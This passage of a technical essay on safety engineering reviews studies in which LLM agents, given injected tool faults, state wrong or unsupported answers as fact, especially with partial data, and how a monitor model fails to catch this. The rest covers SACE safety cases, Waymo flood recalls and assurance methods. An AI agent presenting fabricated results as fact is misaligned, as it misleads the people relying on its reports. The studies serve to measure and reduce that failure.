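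Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked the agents' final answers. They gave four models 30 tasks that used real files and databases, and planned one of nine types of fault in each of 2,100 runs. The models gave the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs. In 6% to 26%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In the rest, they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

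Partial data caused the most trouble. When a tool returned only some of the data, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied them access. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it added up only half the rows. To test whether the response's content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues injected different responses at the same point in the same tasks. Partial data led to false answers in 35% of runs, compared with 16% for an explicit refusal.

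### Warnings, reasoning and monitors

The easiest remedy to try is a warning in the agent's instructions. This sometimes helped a lot in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 71% of tasks when no faults were injected, but only 7% with a temporary silent failure. Warning it that tools might fail, and advising it on how to recover, raised the 7% to 43%. But when Kraishan asked two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, detection did not improve. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data. False answers fell from 17% to 14% overall, but they did not fall when the data was partial.

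The advice on recovery may explain why the first warning worked better. An instruction not to invent data is little help to an agent that hasn't noticed any data is missing. The warning in Zhu and colleagues' tests also came before a fault, so it may help less in ordinary use, where most tools work and unnecessary checks take time.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps agents handle faults. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, false answers rose from 17% to 26%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models flagged faults 9 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. The two results may be compatible, because Kraishan judged detection from what an agent wrote after the tool's response. A model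 that noticed a fault while reasoning privately but did not mention it would have counted as missing it.

Asking an agent to reflect on its failures may not help either. Gupta (2026) reports in *ReliabilityBench* that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one with added self-reflection recovered from 35 of 52. With so few faults, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor. A second, stronger language model checked for problems after an error, and ordinary code checked whether figures in the final answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, and false ones fell from 17% to 11%.

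The monitor helped least with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38% to 32%. A shortened list of rows produces no error, so in most of these runs the monitor never intervened. Even when it checked the answer, the sum matched the rows that the tool had returned. The monitor and the agent depended on the same incomplete data, a kind of shared dependence that Bloomfield and colleagues warn against. An independent count of the rows could have revealed the problem.

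### The faults nobody listed

Fault injection tests only faults that someone thought to model, however many injections a system survives. If 3,000 injections cause no harm, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults drawn from the same list would be harmful. That bound doesn't cover faults missing from the list. DriveFI could find dangerous moments nobody had expected, but only for its 41 fault types. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out malicious tools and errors that spread from one tool to another.

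Field data can reveal faults that analysts did not imagine and show how often known ones occur. Engineers can also test agents against live online services. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites one such benchmark, MCP-Atlas, in which the services sometimes reject requests or return data in an unexpected format. These failures are real, but experimenters cannot easily reproduce them.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records the responses of real tools during a run, then replays the run with one response changed. A developer can then add a fix and test it against exactly the same fault. The best of the five agents tested passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the worst passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong data. A developer could use the same method to turn a failure seen in service into a permanent test.

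Testing combinations of faults also widens the set, but the number of cases grows very quickly. One of DriveFI's drives had 98,400 possible single faults, which make about 4.8 billion pairs. At nine minutes per simulation, testing every pair would take about 80,000 years on one computer. Only a pair of spikes could trigger the A330's flaw, so engineers cannot ignore combinations. They can test all pairs within a small component and use a search like DriveFI's for the whole car.

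Silent failures are the hardest to learn about from field data because they leave no error in the logs. A fault list built from error reports will therefore have plenty of timeouts but few wrong values. To find wrong values, a company has to check a random sample of results against an independent source, even when nothing seems wrong. If 1,000 sampled results all prove correct, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are wrong, as long as its tools and the work it gives them stay much the same.

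## Arguing that a system stays safe outside its design conditions

Fault injection covers only the faults that somebody has listed, and developers have to decide whether a system is safe enough to release while that list is still incomplete. They usually set out their reasons in a safety case. The University of York's SACE guidance describes how to write one that includes an argument about what happens when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for. Version 1.1, which Hawkins and colleagues issued in July 2026, gives the example of a driverless car that meets a flash flood. Three months earlier, a flood in San Antonio, Texas, had swept away one of Waymo's cars, but the example probably dates from the first issue in 2022, because the revision mainly changed the advice on verification.

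### A claim for inside and a claim for outside

SACE safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top. Narrower claims support the main claim, and evidence supports the narrower claims. In SACE the main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and it splits into two:

- G1: the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context.
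- G7: the system remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

The operating context combines the ODD (in SACE, the "operational domain model") with the tasks the system can do by itself and the scenarios its developers expect.

Developers support G1 by listing the hazardous scenarios and writing a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements and limits that control them. This evidence does not support G7. If engineers have tested a car in rain of up to 20 millimetres an hour, they know little about how it will behave at 50. A safety case with only G1 could be correct in every detail and still not apply in such heavy rain.

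### Stage 6: look for deviations, fix them and look again

Stage 6 of the SACE process supports G1. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a system can meet all its safety requirements and still be capable of something dangerous. Engineers therefore search each level of the design for deviations from the intended behaviour. They can use HAZOP before choosing the components, then switch to FMEA, perhaps combined with a fault tree, once they know which camera or radar the system will have.

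They also have to look for functional insufficiencies, where a component performs badly in some conditions without breaking. One SACE example is a passenger shuttle whose cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, which may lead it to drive too close to the footpath.

The usual HAZOP guidewords need careful interpretation for a component that perceives the world, and SACE suggests two new ones, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The flood examples in the table are invented.

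| Guideword | Deviation in perception | Example at a flooded road |
|---|---|---|
| More | Several objects detected where there is one | One sheet of water appears as several puddles |
| Less | Fewer objects detected than there are | Only one of two flooded lanes is detected |
| As well as | An extra area classified as drivable | The flooded verge counts as part of the road |
| Part of | Only part of an object detected | Only the near edge of the water is detected |
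| Other than | An object classified as something else | Water is classified as wet asphalt |
| Intermittent | Detection or classification comes and goes | The water disappears whenever headlights reflect off it |
| Erroneous but credible | Wrong information that looks believable | Water 50 cm deep is estimated at 5 cm |

The guideword "intermittent" would have been a useful prompt for Uber's engineers, whose software kept changing its classification of the woman in Tempe. "Erroneous but credible" describes most of the false data on the Qantas flight, because it passed the range checks. But a guideword only prompts a question, and someone on the team still has to know, for example, that you can't see how deep muddy water is.

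For each deviation that could cause harm, the engineers can change the design, restrict where or how the system operates, or add a safety requirement. For example, an office robot that may miss translucent walls could get an extra sensor of a different type. After a design change, the engineers repeat the search in case the change has created new hazards. The robot's two sensors may now disagree about whether there is a wall ahead, so its software needs a rule for choosing between them. A repeat search could have helped Airbus in the 1990s, when the company added the hold to the A330's angle-of-attack filter to solve one problem and created another.

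### Stage 7: cross the boundary on paper

Stage 7 supports G7 and has five main steps:

1. Describe the surroundings outside the ODD and work out which situations there could be hazardous.
2. Decide how the system will recognise the boundary, and how that recognition could fail.
3. Examine the system's transitions across the boundary.
4. Choose a minimum risk strategy, which sets out how the system should behave outside.
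5. Verify that the system follows the strategy.

A system can end up outside its ODD in several ways. The surroundings may change without warning, as in the flash-flood example. The boundary may be vague, so that a farm robot designed for rain but not snow cannot determine when sleet has become snow. The system may also detect the boundary when nobody is available to take over.

A minimum risk strategy can involve more than reaching a minimal risk condition, such as a car being parked. Often the best strategy is to return to the ODD, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises again. When the weather puts a car outside its ODD, the car cannot change the weather, so it needs another strategy. Hawkins and colleagues compare some strategies to a spacecraft's "safe mode", in which the spacecraft turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and waits for commands.

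### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the regulator NHTSA. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt. Floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in San Antonio earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

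The recall covered 3,791 copies of Waymo's driving system, the oldest from March 2022. On faster roads, the software could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo gave no cause in its filing. The designers may have wanted to avoid sudden stops on fast roads, where another car could hit the robotaxi from behind, but this is a guess.

In ISO 21448's terms, the flood was a triggering condition that exposed a functional insufficiency. Under SACE, G7 needs separate support for three claims: the system is aware when it leaves its ODD, it has a strategy that keeps it safe there, and it crosses the boundary safely. The San Antonio car was apparently aware enough, but its response was wrong. SACE's own example is harder because the flood comes too suddenly for the car to anticipate or avoid.

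Recognition and response can also fail together. In a later recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better detection alone would not correct those priorities.

Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads reached every affected car on 20 April, the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times where flooding on fast roads was more likely. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, describes the final remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report.

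Restricting operation is one of the mitigations in Stage 6, and a company that owns its whole fleet can do it within hours. A car kept away from floodwater doesn't have to stop at the water's edge, but somebody or something has to recognise the risk of flooding in advance.

### Proxies and margins

When a system's sensors cannot measure an ODD limit directly, SACE allows a proxy. For example, if a car's ODD has a maximum rainfall intensity, the car can use the rain sensor for its windscreen wipers and treat the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts below that maximum.

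Rain is a poorer proxy for floods, because water can run down from higher ground after the rain has stopped or come from a burst main on a dry day. The Atlanta newspaper *AJC* asked Waymo how a car would respond to a burst main and got no answer (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Warnings can also come too late. In the Atlanta storm, a month after the San Antonio flood, Waymo's new restrictions did not keep its cars out of the water. Waymo said that streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out, although it described official alerts as only one of its inputs.

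A margin can compensate for imprecise measurement. In SACE's example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. Similarly, suppose a car can safely cross 15 centimetres of floodwater, but its depth estimate may be off by up to 10 centimetres either way. It should cross only if the estimate is 5 centimetres or less, so it will stop at many puddles it could have crossed safely.

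The car also needs enough distance to stop. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with the half-second delay and wet-road braking of 2.5 m/s² from the earlier stopping example, it needs

17.9 × 0.5 + 17.9²/(2 × 2.5) ≈ 73 metres.

If an autonomous car can recognise floodwater only within 40 metres, it must drive no faster than about 13 m/s (29 mph) wherever the road might be flooded. At a higher speed, it could recognise the water correctly but fail to stop before reaching it.

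In Stage 7, engineers consider how recognition could go wrong as the system approaches and crosses the boundary in either direction. Recognition can be mistimed or mistaken, or the system can keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. Several of these errors occurred during floods in 2026.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too late | Atlanta's streets flood before the advisory | Cars are already on the road |
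| Missed | A Waymo in Atlanta enters a flooded road at normal speed | It jerks to a stop in the water |
| False alarm | A Waymo in Austin stops at water that human drivers cross | It blocks traffic |
| Held too long (invented) | A car stays put after the water drains | It blocks traffic without reason |
| Dropped too soon (invented) | A car sets off between two cloudbursts | It meets the next flood |

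The Austin case comes from FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Witnesses said drivers in the next lane had no trouble, but the robotaxi's lane may have been deeper. Even if both lanes were equally shallow, a car that never stopped unnecessarily would probably have too small a safety margin.

Uncertain measurements can also make a car switch repeatedly between stopping and going. If its depth estimate wavers between 4 and 6 centimetres, a single threshold of 5 centimetres would make it stop and start every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the estimate to fall below, say, 2 centimetres for a full minute before the car moves again.

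### Four states and one taxi ride

To examine the transitions, SACE uses a model with four states.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Driving itself | State 1: an ordinary trip | State 2: the car drives itself through a flood |
| Not driving itself | State 3: a person drives on a clear road | State 4: a person drives the car out of the water |

A system may briefly enter state 2, but it should never start driving itself while in that state. Hawkins and colleagues say that if it does, the cause is an error in detection or processing.

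Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at *AJC*, took a Waymo through the Atlanta storm, and her ride passed through several of these states. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. By her account, a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road, stopped for five to ten minutes and got out by itself. Then it chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge and got stuck again, and an agent reversed it out. Her commute, usually 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

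Which state the car was in when it restarted after the car park depends on where the ODD boundary lies. If only floodwater was outside the ODD, the car resumed in state 1, which is normal, and later entered state 2. If the storm was also outside, the car began driving itself in state 2, which should never happen. With a clearly defined boundary, Waymo would have known whether to let the ride continue. In the car park, as in the Cruise collision, a fallback manoeuvre took the car into danger.

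SACE's general table of transitions is too optimistic for a driverless car in rising water. It describes stopping autonomous operation outside the ODD as something that "should be safe", because it ends a high-risk activity. That is reasonable if a competent person takes over, but here it may leave a passenger in a car that nobody is driving.

Handing over control takes time even when a driver is present. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 40 mph, the car travels more than 600 metres in that time, and no one could expect it to recognise a flooded lane from that far away.

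### What to do at the water, and in it

A car that has not yet entered the water can stop, turn round or reverse. Stopping keeps the car out of the flood but may do harm elsewhere. On 18 November 2026, water spouting from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that another was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. It would be better for the car to start looking, before it reaches the flood, for a place to stop that is above the water and out of the traffic.

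Once the car is in the water, staying still can be dangerous too. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 9 square metres floats when the water is about 25 centimetres above the underside, if little leaks in. The tyres lose grip before then, and a current can push the car sideways. If the car stops when the water reaches its underside, and the water rises by a centimetre a minute, it has less than 25 minutes before its tyres lose grip. Knudsen's app at first estimated that roadside support would take 54 minutes.

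Reversing along the route the car has just taken is often the most promising option, because the car has already made it through there, while driving on means entering water of unknown depth. But the road behind may have flooded since, or another car may be in the way, so the strategy must rank the options and include a rule for when to tell the passenger to get out. The general instruction to reach a minimal risk condition does not determine any of these choices.

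A company can also apply a strategy to its whole fleet. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 am, after cars had stalled. On 23 November, it paused service at 4 am, before forecast storms and after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. The early pause is much safer, but its margin is very large because a whole region loses service when some of its streets may flood. It also does not protect against floods that nobody forecast.

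Under SACE, developers should document which risks each group accepts, because the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are rarely the people exposed to it. For example, the drivers delayed on Oak Street had not chosen to take part in a robotaxi service.

The last step is to verify the strategy, which is difficult for floods. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 encounters with floodwater goes wrong, engineers need about 300 encounters without a failure. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo returned to the city in September with faster weather alerts and better flood detection, after driving a few dozen cars there for some weeks without customers. Those drives could have tested the new software on floods only if it had rained hard. Engineers can simulate hundreds of floods, but they then have to show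 that simulated water looks like real water to a camera and a lidar.

The San Francisco stalls happened two months later. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If they were unwilling, Waymo had largely corrected the San Antonio error but still had to work out where the cars should stop.

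### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, also requires a safety case. Philip Koopman was its main author. The standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but lets developers choose how to produce one, whereas SACE sets out a sequence of activities and argument patterns. Much of UL 4600 is a list of prompts, which are topics that developers must either address or justify leaving out. The prompts help most when a team has overlooked a hazard such as flooding. If the team has considered flooding but not what the car should do after it stops, SACE is more useful.

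UL 4600 also extends further into a system's working life by requiring developers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the claim that cars stay out of floodwater, the indicator could be the number of cars stranded in it, with a threshold of zero. The stranding in San Antonio earlier in April would have crossed that threshold before the car reached Salado Creek. Waymo presumably knew about the stranding anyway, so whether the indicator would have prevented the accident depends on how quickly the company acted.

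The driverless-vehicle regulation of 24 June 2026, which also relies on a safety case, built on UN guidelines from 2024. Under the guidelines, a driving system should detect its own faults and recognise the limits of its ODD. If a fault or an ODD limit prevents it from continuing, it should hand over to a user who is ready to drive or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. These expectations largely overlap with SACE's claims about recognition and response, but the guidelines give less detail on how to argue for them.

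The adopted regulation could not take effect before late December 2026, because governments have six months from notification to object under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty through which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United States does not belong to that agreement, so the regulation would not have applied to Waymo's cars in Texas even if it had been in force.

### What SACE leaves out

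Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can analyse only those features outside the ODD that they can imagine. G7 is therefore a claim about every situation outside the operating context, supported by evidence about a few of them. Engineers can narrow this gap by planning for the loss of a capability, whatever the cause. For example, if a car can stop safely without any of its sensors, engineers don't need to list everything that might stop the sensors working. This approach works less well for floods, because the car's equipment may still work and the right response depends on the surroundings.

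SACE also assumes that somebody else has defined "sufficiently safe". That is hard to define outside the ODD, because people might accept a higher risk in a rare flood than on an ordinary trip, but there is no obvious figure for how much higher.

The method deals with one system at a time and does not explicitly cover the extra problems that arise when systems work together. A late weather alert can affect hundreds of robotaxis at once, just as the San Francisco blackout left hundreds of them needing help from the same remote staff. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) shows how widely one weakness can affect a fleet.

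SACE's activities also end before deployment, although developers are meant to think ahead to operation and maintenance. The evidence about floods, however, came from cars already in service.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

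A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk.

In the San Antonio case, the bias might lead an engineer looking for evidence for G7 to accept a test in which the car detects standing water and slows down. The result seems to support the claims that the car recognises the boundary and that it responds safely. An engineer trying to prove the car unsafe would be more likely to ask what happens if the water is deep and the car only slows down.

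Leveson's criticism applies more to SACE's argument patterns than to its activities. The patterns consist of favourable claims, mostly backed by the developers' own reports. But the activities include looking for dangerous behaviour in a design that meets its requirements (Stage 6) and analysing the surroundings outside the ODD, with STPA listed as one way to do so (Stage 7). A team could do this work honestly and then present the results in the safety case, or it could start with the argument diagram and fill in the boxes.

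Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger. Their reply, in an approach they call Assurance 2.0, is to make the search for defeaters part of the safety case. A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or why the evidence for it may be inadequate. The developers record each one and then either refute it, change the design, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is small enough. For the claim "the car is safe when it meets floodwater", the record might include these:

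- The car slows down on fast roads but does not stop. The developers change the software.
- A stopped car may block the only passable lane. They add a search for a better stopping place.
- The water may rise around a stopped car. They add a rule for reversing out.
- The car may fail to detect water at night. They have too little data, so the claim stays open and the cars do not operate in heavy rain after dark.

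Recording the strongest reasons for doubting a safety case, called defeaters, answers much of Leveson's objection about confirmation bias, because a regulator can see how the developers dealt with each one. But it does not remove the incentive behind that bias. A team with a launch date can refute ten weak defeaters and miss the serious one. The search for defeaters will probably work better if people outside the team do it and get credit for what they find. Leveson's own hazard analysis method, STPA, could supply many of the defeaters, so she and the supporters of safety cases are closer in practice than their dispute suggests.

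A defeater that nobody anticipated before launch may still appear in service. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking a safety case to monitors that check its assumptions while the system operates. If an assumption fails, the software marks the claim that depends on it as "reopened" and attaches the log. Another kind of monitor tracks a confidence score for each claim and reopens the claim if its score drops below a threshold such as 0.95. After a change or a persistent alert, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first.

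For the flooded roads, one assumption could be that warnings reach the cars before the streets flood. If this was true in 39 of the first 40 storms, the score is 97.5%. Two more late warnings lower it to 39 out of 42, or about 93%, which reopens the claim in every city that relies on the same alerts. By then, warnings have come late in three storms, which is a weakness of such scores. For an assumption this important, a single late warning should probably be enough to reopen the claim.

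Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework that works before deployment, so they have not yet shown that claims can be reopened reliably in service. They demonstrate it on a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation exceeds one limit, and above a higher limit it halts and waits for retrieval. This behaviour is simple enough to verify mathematically, but it leaves the robot where it has measured dangerous radiation, and while halted it ignores its operator's commands. A proof that the robot always halts above the higher limit would support a claim that it follows its strategy, but the strategy itself would still need to be justified, as it would for a car that stops in a flood.

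Assumption monitors can still check only the assumptions somebody wrote down, so it helps to monitor outcomes too. A count of cars stranded in water will rise whether the cause is a late alert, a burst main or something no analyst considered. But it rises only after a car gets stuck, and someone may be inside. Knudsen was in the car stranded in Atlanta, although both cars in San Antonio were empty.
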